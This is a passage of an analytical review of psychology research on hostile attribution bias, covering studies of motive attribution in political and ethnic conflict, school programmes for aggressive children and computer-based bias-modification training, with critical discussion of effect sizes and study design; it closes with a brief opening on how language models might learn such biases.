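When one group attacks another on purpose, the attack is hard to explain by luck or circumstance, so the two sides disagree about the motive instead. *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) proposes that people think their own side fights out of love for its members and the other side fights out of hatred.

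They first asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans to rate the motives of either their own party or the opposing one. They then asked 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel. The Americans used a seven-point scale and the others a four-point scale:

| Who gave the ratings | Whose motives they rated | Love of own group | Hatred of the other |
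|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | Own party | 4.47 | 3.63 |
| Americans | Opposing party | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis | Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Israelis | Palestinians | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians | Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| Palestinians | Israelis | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All three samples showed the predicted pattern, although the Palestinians rated their own side's love and hatred almost equally. Waytz and colleagues also report no reliable difference between Democrats and Republicans, but only 19% of the Americans were Republicans, so that comparison is weak.

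In these ratings, only Palestinians attributed more hatred to the other side than that side reported. Israelis rated Palestinian hatred at 3.27, almost exactly the 3.29 that Palestinians gave themselves. The two samples disagreed instead about Palestinians' love of their own people, which Palestinians rated at 3.34 and Israelis at only 2.23. When rating Israelis' motives, they disagreed mostly about hatred, which Palestinians rated 1.15 points higher than Israelis did. A group may flatter itself when it describes its own motives, so neither set of answers is reliable. Waytz and colleagues therefore use "bias" to mean a tendency in people's answers, not necessarily a mistake.

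In another sample, of 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence more to hatred than to love were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23) or vote for a peace deal (−0.15). Both correlations are weak, and the causation could run the other way, because people who oppose a deal have a motive to believe that the other side is full of hate.

Waytz and colleagues tested whether people would change their ratings for money. They asked 331 Americans to rate both parties and offered some of them payment for rating the opposing party accurately. People who weren't offered payment rated the opposing party's hatred at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. Those who were offered payment rated its hatred at 4.35 and its love at 4.70, reversing the usual pattern.

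We can roughly check these answers against the ratings participants gave their own parties, which averaged 4.09 for hatred and 4.66 for love. By that standard, participants without a financial incentive overestimated the opposing party's hatred by about 1.2 points and underestimated its love by about 0.8. Those with an incentive were nearly right about both.

People therefore seem able to describe their opponents much as the opponents describe themselves, but usually don't. Waytz and colleagues suggest two reasons. Members of a group show affection mainly to each other and anger mainly to their rivals, so each side sees more of the other's anger than its affection. People may also want to think badly of their rivals. Offering money could counter either one, by making people think harder or by giving them a reason to be fair, so the experiment can't separate the two.

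It is also unclear how much the participants changed their minds. To win the money, they had to guess which answer the researchers would count as accurate, and they may have given the answer they expected from the other party without believing it. Some real change is likely, because some of their other opinions also shifted, which playing along would not explain. But this change was much smaller than the change in the ratings of love and hate. Those who could earn money were slightly more optimistic about a political agreement and slightly less inclined to see the opposing party as incapable of change (both d = 0.24). They were not significantly more willing to negotiate or more likely to expect an agreement that would benefit both sides.

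### Correcting beliefs about the other side

Researchers can measure how much a political party's members dislike a proposal, but not how much love motivates the party. If Democrats in a state legislature want to redraw the electoral districts, for example, researchers can ask Democratic voters how much Republicans will dislike the plan and compare their answers with how much Republicans say they dislike it. Psychologists use the term "meta-perception" for a belief about how another group sees one's own group.

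Lees and Cikara (2019), in *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts*, studied such beliefs in seven experiments and a survey, with 4,282 people in all. Participants consistently overestimated how negatively the other group viewed their group's actions in several competitive settings, but not in cooperative ones. The researchers knew the other group's actual opinions, so they could show that these beliefs were false alarms, which was not possible with the love and hate ratings.

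Lees and Cikara found that people overestimated how negatively rivals, an unnamed group, and even members of their own group would react. So a general expectation that people will object to things may explain part of the error, and a belief that the other side is especially hostile may explain only the rest.

In American politics, people with more exaggerated expectations were also more likely to think that the opposing party was being deliberately obstructive. People attributed fewer bad motives to the other party when researchers told them that their expectations were wrong. Correcting people's expectations is more practical than paying them, because it requires only an opinion poll and a way to publicise the results.

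The result has also held up outside the United States. *The general fault in our fault lines* repeated two of the experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using whatever division was important locally. People in most places overestimated the other side's negativity, and correcting them again reduced the bad motives they attributed to it. Few of the findings discussed so far have been replicated so broadly. But people who have just learned that the other side is less hostile than they thought can easily guess what the researchers hope they will say next. Following up some weeks later, after they have returned to their usual news and friends, would better test whether the correction lasts.

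Personal contact may provide the same correction more gradually. Guvensoy (2025) studied Black and white people in Britain, Turks and Kurds in Turkey, and Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland. All six groups tended to overestimate how badly the other group thought of them, but people who had more positive contact with the other group were more accurate. Contact may have taught them what the others thought, or people who already expected a friendly reception may have been more willing to seek contact.

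## Teaching aggressive children to consider accidents

Programmes for aggressive children teach them to consider that a classmate who bumps into them in the corridor may have done it by accident. Psychologists call this attribution retraining. The programmes take this approach because they cannot tell children what the classmate meant, whereas Lees and Cikara could correct people's expectations of a rival party by telling them what its members had said in a survey. Researchers can also use trials of attribution retraining to test whether hostile attribution causes aggression, which they could not do with correlations.

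### BrainPower

BrainPower is a 12-lesson programme that Cynthia Hudley and Sandra Graham first tested in a trial published in 1993. *Reducing aggressive behavior and increasing motivation in school* (Hudley, Graham and Taylor, 2007) describes groups of six children in grades 3 to 6, four of them aggressive and two not, who meet twice a week for six weeks.

The first lessons teach children to read cues. In "The Intention Detective", they spend two days watching the playground and collecting evidence about what other children intend, then explain to the group how they classified it. The next lessons teach them to start by assuming an accident when the cues are unclear. They act out events such as a peer spilling their milk, list possible causes and decide which is a sensible guess. The last lessons teach them how to respond, and include rules for dangerous situations, such as finding an adult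 at once if somebody threatens them.

Some of the reasons leaders give for assuming an accident are practical. A child who does so keeps his friends and stays out of trouble with teachers and parents. These are also good reasons not to retaliate when a spill was deliberate, so a boy could learn from the lessons to restrain himself while still believing that his classmates meant harm.

In the first trial, Hudley and Graham selected 108 African-American boys, some aggressive and some not, according to their teachers and classmates. They randomly assigned the boys to BrainPower, to a placebo programme that also took them out of class, or to no programme. Teachers did not know which programme a boy had attended.

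Only the BrainPower boys became significantly less likely to see hostile intent in stories, say they would be angry, or approve of retaliation. But the lessons had used similar stories, so the boys may just have learned which answers the adults preferred.

The laboratory test was more convincing. Within a month of the last lesson, the aggressive boys worked with a partner on a puzzle that the researchers had made impossible. Boys who had taken BrainPower were less likely than the others to think that their partner had made them fail on purpose. They were also less angry and less verbally aggressive during the task (Frey et al., 2005).

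Teachers also rated the aggressive boys in BrainPower as less aggressive than before. Ratings of the other groups did not change significantly, but this alone doesn't show that the groups differed. The number of suspensions and detentions did not change, although the records included offences such as truancy that the lessons did not address.

### The larger trial

The second trial randomly assigned 384 boys in four schools to the same three conditions, with school aides instead of graduate students leading the groups. Aggressive boys in BrainPower again made fewer hostile attributions afterwards. Hudley and colleagues report that this was still true 12 months later, but Frey et al., describing what appears to be the same trial, report that the improvement had disappeared by then. Hudley and colleagues developed the programme and ran the trials, so they know the data best, but they also have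 more reason to describe the results favourably. The one-year effect on attribution is therefore uncertain.

Teachers in this trial rated self-control instead of aggression, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Hudley and colleagues then counted how many boys had moved closer to the average for non-aggressive boys than to the average for aggressive ones. By this measure, 43% of boys in BrainPower improved, compared with 21% in the placebo programme and 18% in neither. A year later, 28% of the improved BrainPower boys had slipped back, compared with half of the improved boys in the other groups. So about 31% of the BrainPower boys improved and maintained it for a year, compared with about 10% of the other boys.

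Those figures are less impressive than they would be as the trial's main result, because the researchers turned to them after finding no significant difference in the ratings themselves. Counting boys who cross a cutoff can also exaggerate a small change, because a boy who moves from just below it to just above it counts as much as one who has changed completely.

Hudley and colleagues also tested whether attribution and behaviour changed together. Teachers rated aggressive boys in BrainPower as having more self-control if the boys saw less hostility at the end of the programme (a correlation of −0.51). The boys' attributions at that point also predicted their self-control six months later (−0.24). In the other two groups, attribution and self-control were mostly unrelated.

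This doesn't show that attribution changed first. If the boys' self-control scores at the two times correlated at about 0.5, the earlier correlation of −0.51 would by itself produce a later one of about −0.25. It is also puzzling that the other groups showed no link, because if seeing hostility makes boys lose control, it should do so whether or not they have taken a course. Perhaps some boys in the BrainPower group took the lessons seriously and improved in every way, while others ignored them. That would make attribution and self-control correlate in that group even if neither affected the other.

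The developers later combined eight BrainPower lessons with others on apologising and schoolwork, and randomly assigned 66 boys to take this longer course or no course. While attempting another impossible puzzle, boys who had taken the course attributed less hostility to an unseen partner, and 30% of their remarks were negative, compared with 54% in the other group. Their teachers noticed more cooperation in class but no difference in negative social behaviour. So in two of the three randomised trials, boys became less suspicious without a clear improvement in teachers' ratings of their social behaviour.

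### Fast Track

The Fast Track trial, whose interview questions came up earlier, was far more ambitious than BrainPower. McCabe, Godwin and colleagues (2024) report in *Fast Track Intervention Effects and Mechanisms of Action Through Established Adulthood* that, in the early 1990s, teachers at 55 schools in poor, high-crime parts of the United States rated 9,594 kindergarten children for behaviour problems. The researchers then asked the parents of the 40% rated worst about behaviour at home, and selected 891 children with the highest combined scores. They had already randomly assigned clusters of schools to the programme or a control group, so 445 of these children were in the programme and 446 were controls.

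The programme ran from first to tenth grade. In elementary school, children practised social skills in "friendship groups", had tutoring and spent arranged time with classmates who might become friends. Parents attended classes on managing behaviour and received home visits, and teachers gave the whole class lessons on emotions and social problems. In later years, the programme held meetings about peer pressure, drugs, relationships and jobs, and provided individual plans for each teenager.

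Carre et al. (2014) report that children in the programme made fewer hostile attributions in elementary school than the control group. They also thought of better solutions to conflicts and were less likely to react aggressively when provoked. *Social information-processing patterns mediate the impact of preventive intervention* (Dodge and Godwin, 2013) tested whether such changes explained the programme's later effects. After ninth grade, children in the programme scored 0.16 standard deviations lower on antisocial behaviour. Dodge and Godwin attributed 27% of this difference to three changes combined: fewer hostile attributions, better responses to social problems and a lower opinion of aggression.

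That is 27% of a small effect, or about 0.04 standard deviations, and hostile attribution accounts for only part of it.

Even this figure assumes that the link between children's thinking and their later behaviour is causal, which randomisation can't guarantee. A mediation analysis estimates how much the programme changed the children's thinking, then how strongly that thinking predicts later behaviour, and multiplies the two. Random assignment supports the first estimate, but the second is a correlation between children, even after statistical adjustment, because nobody randomly assigned children within the programme to become less suspicious.

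*The randomized controlled trial Fast Track multilevel intervention for children* reports that parents in the programme used less physical punishment. A boy whose father stops hitting him might become less suspicious and, separately, less aggressive. The analysis would then overstate how much the change in his attributions reduced his aggression, because his father's behaviour had caused both changes. Pasalich, Witkiewitz and colleagues (2016), in *Indirect effects of the Fast Track intervention on conduct disorder symptoms*, examined harsh discipline and parental warmth as explanations for the programme's effects.

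The timing is limited evidence that changes in the children's thinking reduced their antisocial behaviour. Those changes came before the antisocial behaviour measured in ninth grade, but the programme had also reduced aggression in elementary school, so the children's thinking may not have changed first.

McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which components worked, because every family in the programme was offered all of them. To isolate the effect of the lessons on intent, the study would have needed some families to receive everything else without them.

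By age 31, few benefits remained on average. At 25, 59% of the programme group and 69% of the control group had had a mental health, behaviour or substance problem. At 31, the figures were 44% and 43%. McCabe and colleagues also examined whether the programme had effects through particular childhood skills. One set, covering hostile attribution, problem-solving and recognising emotions, did not significantly explain differences in adult crime or behaviour problems, though it did explain a small difference in a score for happiness and other strengths. Better behaviour towards other children had much wider effects, including fewer convictions.

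This comparison is weaker evidence against attribution than it seems, because the analysis held children's behaviour constant when estimating the effect of their thinking. If seeing less hostility makes a child fight less, and fighting less keeps him out of prison, that benefit would count as an effect of his behaviour.

### Children who persuade themselves

A much shorter exercise comes closer to changing attribution alone. In *Can Self-Persuasion Reduce Hostile Attribution Bias in Young Children?* (2018), van Dijk, Thomaes and colleagues thought that suspicious children might reject an adult's reassurance, so they asked the children to come up with it themselves. Each child recorded a video, supposedly for pupils at other schools, about four stories in which one child upsets another. Children in the self-persuasion group explained why the character might not have meant any harm, while the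 control group only described the stories. A second experiment added a group who listened to the experimenter make the same case.

The experiments included 83 children aged 4 to 8 and 121 aged 6 to 9, all with high hostile attribution scores. Right after the video, another researcher, who did not know which group each child was in, tested the children with new stories. The children then found that a toy they had chosen as a gift was missing, and heard that the previous child had probably taken it. They picked ten stickers for that child from a box that included some torn ones, and said why they thought the child had taken the toy.

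| | Exp. 1: self-persuasion | Exp. 1: control | Exp. 2: self-persuasion | Exp. 2: adult persuasion | Exp. 2: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile answers to stories, before | 58% | 58% | 60% | 62% | 58% |
| Hostile answers to stories, after | 28% | 49% | 25% | 26% | 52% |
| Hostile answers about the missing toy | 20% | 22% | 33% | 29% | 47% |
| Torn stickers given | 17% | 32% | 27% | 27% | 32% |

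Both kinds of persuasion roughly halved the hostile answers to stories, and an adult's explanation worked as well as the child's own. The effect was much less clear for the missing toy, where none of the differences in hostile answers was significant. In the first experiment, though, the control group gave so few hostile answers about the toy that there was little room for improvement.

The effect on stickers in the first experiment is hard to explain by a change in attribution. Children who had persuaded themselves gave away about half as many torn stickers as the others, but they were just as suspicious of the child who had taken their toy. Perhaps recording a helpful message put them in a kinder mood. A standard test of the sticker result gave p = 0.014, but because the scores were heavily skewed, Van Dijk and colleagues treat it as non-significant overall, with an effect only among boys.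 The second experiment found no significant effect on stickers, or on how "stupid" the children called the supposed thief in a note to a friend.

These experiments were too small to rule out the effect on aggression that we should expect. In the second one, self-persuasion lowered hostile answers to stories by about 1.3 standard deviations compared with the control group. Verhoef and colleagues' meta-analysis found an average link between hostile attribution and aggression of d = 0.33, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. If that link were entirely causal, aggression should fall by 1.3 × 0.16, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The observed difference in torn stickers was about that large, but with 40 children in each group, a difference had to reach about 0.45 standard deviations to be significant.

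### Teaching that people can change

Another approach, for adolescents, addresses beliefs about character rather than accidents. Someone who thinks people never change may take one nasty remark as proof that a classmate is a nasty person. Yeager and colleagues (2013) found that adolescents who held this view made more hostile attributions. Teaching them that people can change reduced those attributions, and in one experiment the reduction was still present eight months later.

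That is a long time for such an effect to last. However, if aggression falls after such lessons, the change in attribution may not be the cause. A teenager who believes that a bully can change may feel less need for revenge even when he is sure the bully meant to hurt him.

### A programme for whole classes

The 4Rs programme (Reading, Writing, Respect and Resolution) teaches whole classes, not only aggressive children. Teachers use children's books to discuss anger, listening and negotiation. *High quality implementation of 4Rs + MTP increases classroom emotional support* (Gómez, Brown and Downer, 2023) summarises a randomised trial in which children at 4Rs schools made fewer hostile attributions than other children after one year. After two years, their teachers also rated them as less aggressive.

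The theory predicts this order, and this is the clearest example among these trials. But the children reported their own attributions while their teachers rated their aggression, so one measure may have detected change sooner than the other. Independent observers also found that the programme had improved how teachers and pupils treated each other. A calmer classroom could make children less suspicious at first and less aggressive later, without the first change causing the second.

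A newer version, 4Rs + MTP, adds coaching in which teachers receive feedback on videos of their lessons. Researchers tested it with 5,081 children in 60 New York elementary schools, randomly assigning 31 of the schools to the programme. Preliminary results after one year showed less aggression and fewer conduct problems, without the year's delay seen with the earlier version. However, the teachers who rated the children knew whether they had taught the programme, so they may have noticed improvements they hoped to see.

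Gómez and colleagues also estimated how likely each teacher was to carry out the programme well. Among the teachers most likely to do so, those in programme schools gave their pupils more emotional support than similar teachers in other schools, and their pupils missed less school. These benefits have little to do with whether children assume a bump was deliberate.

### Week-by-week changes

Most trials measure children only before and after a programme, so they can miss the order in which changes happen. In *Capturing mechanisms of change*, Alsem, Keulen and colleagues (2022) developed a short questionnaire for children to answer weekly. They tried it for four weeks with 223 Dutch schoolchildren aged 7 to 12 who were not in treatment.

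The week-to-week link between hostility and aggression had a standardised effect of 0.30. Children were also less aggressive in weeks when they controlled their anger better (−0.14). Together, hostility and anger control explained 17% of the week-to-week variation in each child's aggression.

It is doubtful that the questionnaire measured hostile attribution, though. Children rated statements such as "This week people were mean to me" and "This week people wanted to bother me". A child whose classmates really had bullied him that week should agree with both, even if he has no hostile bias. The answers correlated at only 0.15 to 0.24 with a standard test using ambiguous stories. The finding may therefore mean mostly that children fight more in weeks when others pick on them.

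Alsem and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not test whether attribution or aggression came first, because they compared the two within the same week. The method would be more informative if researchers used it during a programme such as BrainPower and replaced the questions about how others had behaved with ambiguous stories.

### Does changing attribution reduce aggression?

Van Dijk and colleagues cite a 2006 meta-analysis by Wilson and Lipsey, which found that programmes of this kind reduced aggression by an average of 0.26 standard deviations. If we picked at random one child who had completed such a programme and one who had not, the first would be less aggressive about 57% of the time. Fast Track's effect was smaller, at 0.16, but it was measured on antisocial behaviour in general, when the children were already in ninth grade.

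The 0.26 measures the effect of whole programmes, many of which also teach children to manage anger and solve problems. Van Dijk and colleagues note that nobody knows how much of it comes from attribution retraining. By the earlier calculation, even a very large change in attribution would reduce aggression by only about 0.2 standard deviations, so retraining probably doesn't explain most of the 0.26.

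The trials give good evidence that teaching can change how children explain ambiguous harm in stories, and the puzzle tasks suggest that the change sometimes extends to real partners. There is also reasonable evidence that programmes which include such teaching make children somewhat less aggressive. It is still uncertain whether children become less aggressive because they explain harm differently. Of the longer programmes, BrainPower comes closest to testing attribution, but it also taught boys how to respond, and its effects on teachers' ratings were inconsistent. A better trial would give every child the same lessons on anger and responses, add lessons on intent for a random half, and measure attribution and aggression every few weeks. Computer-based training is another way to change interpretation while changing little else.

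### Children whose peers really are hostile

Teaching a child to assume that a bump was an accident helps him only if he overestimates hostility. If Sam's suspicion in the earlier example were accurate for his school, assuming an accident would make him wrong about nearly three out of four bumps.

Hudley and colleagues acknowledge that many children live among peers who sometimes do want to hurt them, and write that they want to teach accuracy rather than blanket trust. The lessons on reading cues fit that aim and should help in any school, because a child who reads cues better will make fewer mistakes about both accidental and deliberate harm. The lessons on assuming an accident when the cues are unclear are riskier, because the right assumption depends on how the other children behave.

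The developers also used BrainPower in an after-school programme for children in public housing in southern California, where violence was common. Perceptions of hostile intent fell or stayed the same among 46 children who attended regularly, and rose or stayed higher among 40 similar children who were not in the programme. Hudley and colleagues describe these perceptions as inappropriate, but they did not measure how often other children in the neighbourhood meant harm. (They did not assign children to the programme at random either, and counted only those who attended at least 75% of the activities.)

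Mistaking a deliberate act for an accident may do a child little harm if the child still responds sensibly. Walking away from a deliberate shove can be wiser than starting a fight, and the BrainPower rule about fetching an adult applies to open threats. But bullies may return to a child who never objects.

Hudley and colleagues report that the first trial did not harm the non-aggressive boys, whose scores did not change. But those scores recorded what the boys thought and did, not what other children did to them. The researchers had already asked classmates to name the aggressive boys, and could also have asked them, before and after the lessons, which boys other children picked on.

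## Computer training to change hostile interpretations

Cognitive bias modification isolates the effect of changing interpretation better than programmes such as BrainPower do. People repeatedly judge ambiguous faces or stories on a computer, which marks non-hostile judgments as correct. Researchers first developed the method for anxiety.

Hiemstra, Orobio De Castro and Thomaes (2018), in *Reducing Aggressive Children's Hostile Attributions*, argue that computer training may suit aggressive children better than lessons do. They think people make hostile attributions automatically, while lessons require reflection. Some children may also not want to give up a suspicion that has protected them.

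### Moving the point at which a face looks angry

The best-known exercise comes from *Increasing recognition of happiness in ambiguous facial expressions reduces anger* (Penton-Voak, Thomas and colleagues, 2013). For their own version, Hiemstra and colleagues photographed nine boys from an acting class, each looking happy and then angry. They used software to blend each pair of photographs into a series of 15 images, from fully happy to fully angry, with ambiguous faces in the middle.

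The participant sees each image for half a second, in random order, and says whether the face is happy or angry. Most people's answers switch fairly abruptly from "happy" to "angry" at some point in the series. The researchers call this the balance point and estimate it from the share of images the person calls angry.

During training, the computer tells the participant whether each answer is correct, but it sets the boundary between happy and angry two images closer to the angry end than the participant's own balance point. If the balance point is the seventh image, the computer marks "happy" as correct for the first nine images and "angry" as correct for the rest. The next day, the researchers measure the balance point again and set the boundary two images past the new one.

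The ninth image is 57% of the way from happy to angry, so the boy is learning to overlook some real anger. He should make fewer false alarms, but probably also more misses.

The University of Bristol's press release *Seeing happiness in ambiguous facial expressions reduces aggressive behaviour* (2013) describes three experiments by Penton-Voak's team. In the first, with 40 healthy adults, those who had learned to see more happiness reported less anger and aggression. The second involved 46 adolescents whom courts or schools had referred to a youth programme because they were often aggressive and at high risk of committing crimes. Those who received the training reported less aggression. Programme staff, who kept records for a week before and two weeks after the training, also recorded fewer aggressive incidents.

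The third experiment, with 53 adults, used no feedback. Looking at one kind of image for a long time changes how similar images appear afterwards, so one group looked only at angry faces and the other at an equal mix of angry and happy ones. The angry-only group then saw more happiness in ambiguous faces, and they too reported less anger and aggression. This result is useful because few participants would guess that the researchers expected angry faces to make them calmer.

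Penton-Voak and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that these experiments provide strong evidence that the way people process emotion helps to cause aggression. The evidence on observed behaviour comes from only 46 adolescents. If the two groups were of equal size, they would have to differ by about 0.6 standard deviations for the result to be significant, which is more than twice the average effect of the much longer programmes for aggressive children.

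### Trials with clinically referred boys

Hiemstra and colleagues tested the exercise at Dutch special schools for children with behaviour problems. In their first trial, 59 boys aged 9 to 14 practised for five to ten minutes a day for five days, with or without feedback. Boys who received feedback called 50% of the faces angry before training and 29% afterwards, while those who did not went from 48% to 52%. Teachers who did not know which boys had received feedback recorded aggression in the weeks before and after, and it fell by about the same amount in both groups.

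In the second trial, 75 boys practised for three days. The share of faces that the trained boys called angry fell from 49% to 41%, while the control group again barely changed. Each boy then created a profile page and received ambiguous comments, such as "..Sick!", that he thought came from other boys. He could reply, raise or lower each of those boys' earnings by up to €2, and say whether they had wanted to be mean to him.

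The training had no significant effect on any of these. On a scale from 0 to 4, the trained boys rated the others' hostility at 1.30 and the control group at 1.55. Of the trained boys, 30% replied aggressively, compared with 16% of the control group. This difference is the opposite of the intended effect, but it could easily be due to chance.

So the boys judged faces differently but did not detectably change how they judged remarks. The result for aggression is therefore weak evidence against the social information processing model, because the model does not predict a kinder reply from a boy who still thinks a comment is mean. The trials were also too small to rule out a modest effect.

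Another possibility is that these boys had no bias in reading faces before training. They called about half of the images angry, which is what we might expect from someone with no bias, since the series runs evenly from happy to angry. After training, they called fewer than a third angry. Hiemstra and colleagues write that the first trial moved boys from a hostile bias to an unbiased interpretation, but without non-aggressive boys for comparison, it is at least as plausible that the training gave them a benign bias.

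The evidence that angry people misread ambiguous faces is mixed. Hiemstra and colleagues cite several studies in which aggressive people saw these faces more negatively than others did. *Trait anger and negative interpretation bias in neutral face perception* describes an experiment in which young adults prone to anger were no more likely than others to call a blend of happy and angry expressions angry.

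### Completing stories kindly

Other researchers train judgments of intent with stories. *Interpretation bias modification for hostility* (Van Teffelen, Lobbestael and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which someone near you laughs very loudly. The next sentence says he is "unaw_re" of how loud he is, and the participant must fill in the missing letter. The participant then answers whether he is trying to annoy others, and the computer marks "no" as correct. The participant can't finish the exercise without reading the benign explanation, and the question tests whether she has understood it.

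In an experiment by Hawkins and Cougle (2013), one training session of 64 stories made students' interpretations more benign or more hostile, depending on which answers the computer rewarded. After benign training, the students were also less angry when someone insulted them.

*The effects of a novel hostile interpretation bias modification paradigm* (AlMoghrabi, Huijding and Franken, 2018) used pictures instead of written stories, which leave out faces and gestures. The researchers randomly assigned 80 students to benign or hostile training. AlMoghrabi's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Bias Modification for Aggression-Related Biases of Attention and Interpretation* (2020), describes one picture of a child whose drawing another child has ruined. Students chose between "on purpose because he dislikes him" and "by accident because he bumped against him", and the computer marked one answer correct.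 After the training, the students played a game in which they could blast a supposed opponent with noise, similar to the one in the experiment by Puzzo and colleagues.

Benign training made interpretations more benign, but hostile training had no overall effect. The links with aggression that AlMoghrabi and colleagues emphasise are correlations within each group. Students whose interpretations improved more during benign training reported less anger and verbal aggression, and students who did better at the hostile training were more aggressive in the noise game. Students were randomly assigned to a type of training but not to how well they responded to it, so these correlations could have other causes. For example, an easy-going student might accept the benign answers more readily and get angry less often even if the training didn't calm her.

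*CBM-I Training and Its Effect on Interpretations of Intent* (AlMoghrabi, Franken and colleagues, 2021) describes the team's attempt to repeat the findings with 120 students and a neutral control group. (CBM-I stands for cognitive bias modification of interpretation.) This time the students filled in missing letters, as in the story version. After one session of 40 pictures, the benign group judged new pictures less hostile than the control group did, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.044). The training had no significant effect on how the students rated the faces in the pictures, how they interpreted ambiguous sentences, or how much anger and aggression they reported.

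Students in the hostile group got 27% of their answers wrong, compared with 14% in the benign group. AlMoghrabi and colleagues suggest that some of them refused to give the hostile answer even though the computer kept marking them wrong. If so, people don't automatically adopt whatever interpretation the computer rewards.

### What people say about their own aggression

Most of the evidence that this training reduces aggression comes from self-reports. These are vulnerable to demand effects, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. In both of AlMoghrabi's experiments, students spent a session judging whether people had caused harm deliberately and being marked right or wrong. The researchers then asked them how they would react if someone bumped into their table and spilled coffee over their notes. A student in the benign group could easily have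 guessed which answer the researchers preferred.

Good control training gives both groups similar reasons to report an improvement. Van Teffelen and colleagues assigned 135 adults with clinical levels of hostility to eight sessions of either benign training or a neutral version about, for example, a friend who sees a squirrel in the park. They also measured aggression with a task in which people stick pins into a doll that represents someone. The table gives average scores before and after:

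| | Benign training | Neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile thinking, self-reported | 23.2 → 15.7 | 23.8 → 15.5 |
| Aggression, self-reported | 71.7 → 53.7 | 66.4 → 51.1 |
| Pins stuck into the doll | 10.2 → 7.0 | 11.1 → 11.2 |

In both groups, self-reported hostile thinking fell by more than a standard deviation. Some of this fall probably occurred because people selected for high scores tend to score lower when measured again, and some may reflect a wish to report progress. If researchers had compared the benign training with no training, they could easily have credited the training with the whole improvement. Van Teffelen and colleagues calculate that a small trial by Vassilopoulos and colleagues, which compared trained aggressive boys with peers who waited without training, found an effect on hostile interpretation of d = 2.21, whereas their own largest effect was 0.33.

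The pin results are the opposite of what demand effects would produce, since behaviour improved but self-reports did not improve more than in the control group. Van Teffelen and colleagues report an effect of d = −0.29 but acknowledge that it may be a false positive. They used Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of the scores (the square of the standard deviation) equals their average. After the training, the variance in both groups was more than ten times the average, so unless they corrected for this, the result is less certain than it appears.

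### Two meta-analyses

Two teams pooled this research and reached different conclusions. Ciesinski, Himelein-Wachowiak and colleagues (2023) concluded in *A systematic review with meta-analysis of cognitive bias modification interventions* that the training reduces aggression. AlMoghrabi, Verhoef and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Effects of Cognitive Bias Modification on Hostile Interpretation Bias* that there is not enough evidence to use it for that purpose.

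| | Ciesinski and colleagues | AlMoghrabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised studies | 29 | 16 |
| People | 2,334 | 1,449 |
| What the training changed | Interpretation, attention or both | Interpretation |
| Average effect on aggression | −0.23 | −0.28 |

The more sceptical team found the slightly larger effect, so the teams disagree about how to interpret the average. AlMoghrabi and colleagues also found medium effects on hostile interpretation (−0.62) and benign interpretation (0.71), but these were significant only on tests that resembled the training. The effect on aggression was significant only for self-reports. On other measures it was small, and it fell to zero when they excluded one study with an exceptionally large effect.

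Ciesinski and colleagues' follow-up analyses also weaken their conclusion. Training people to direct their attention differently did not reduce aggression, and interpretation training no longer did once the researchers accounted for how aggressive participants had been beforehand. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore reflect differences in aggression that existed before the training.

In *One research question, two meta-analyses, three conclusions* (2024), van Dijk, AlMoghrabi and Leijten give three reasons why the two meta-analyses disagree. The teams defined the training and its outcomes differently, and the measured effect depends on whether researchers measure aggression by self-report. The third reason is that there are too few studies to reliably compare groups of them, such as those that used self-reports and those that did not. Such a comparison can miss a large difference,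 so a non-significant result doesn't show that the effect is the same in both groups. An effect that is significant for self-reports but not for other measures also may not really differ between them.

Van Dijk and AlMoghrabi's commentary concludes that the training can change interpretations in experiments but does not work by itself as a treatment for aggression. They also worked on the sceptical meta-analysis, so they are not neutral, but their conclusion about treatment fits the trials well. The claim that training can change interpretations is a little too strong, because if interpretations change only on tests that resemble the training, people may have learned how to do the test. The review *Web-Based Cognitive Bias Modification Interventions for Psychiatric Disorders* raises the same possibility about studies that train and test people on one task.

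We can estimate the fall in aggression in the same way as for the children who persuaded themselves. If the training changed interpretation everywhere by 0.62 standard deviations, aggression should fall by 0.62 × 0.16, or about 0.10. The pooled estimate of 0.28 is nearly three times that, which is another reason to suspect that self-reports exaggerate the benefit. But a real effect of 0.10 could still go unnoticed, because a single trial would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more people than took part in all 29 of Ciesinski's studies combined.

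### From the screen to a real provocation

Defenders of bias modification can reply that when training fails to change a bias, the result is weak evidence about whether changing the bias would help. *Confusing procedures with process when appraising the impact of cognitive bias modification* makes this argument about anxiety and similar problems. Its reanalysis of an earlier meta-analysis found that emotional vulnerability did change when the training changed the bias.

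The distinction is right, and it is why Hiemstra's trials don't refute the theory. But if researchers pick out the successful trials afterwards, and judge success by a test that resembles the training, they may be selecting the trials whose participants best understood which answers the researchers wanted. Those participants would probably also give the preferred answers about their feelings.

The evidence for training with faces would be more convincing if it changed how people explained a spilled drink, and if observers who did not know who had been trained then saw less aggression in the trained group. Iselin and colleagues describe Hiemstra's trials as an exception among treatments that otherwise reduced both hostile attribution and aggression. The sceptical meta-analysis suggests that Hiemstra's result is more typical, at least among computer exercises.

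A boy could learn the right answers and still hit someone for several reasons. Hiemstra and colleagues suggest he might conclude that people can be angry without looking it, which would leave him as suspicious as before. He might also apply the lesson only when he has time to think. In the account by Verhoef and colleagues described earlier, a child who is very emotionally aroused may hit someone without judging intent at all, so better judgment would not help.

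The usual procedure does little to prepare a boy for moments when he is annoyed. In Hiemstra's first trial, the researchers sent a boy back to class if he seemed agitated when he arrived for training, and tried again later in the day. This happened 11 times. It was a sensible way to get reliable answers, but the boys practised only when they were fairly calm. Researchers could instead mildly provoke participants before some practice sessions, then test whether those who had practised while annoyed behaved better the next time someone annoyed them.

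## How language models acquire human biases

If a language model judges motives as people do, it probably learned to do so in training. It can't have had the experiences that may make a child suspicious, such as having violent parents or being rejected by classmates.

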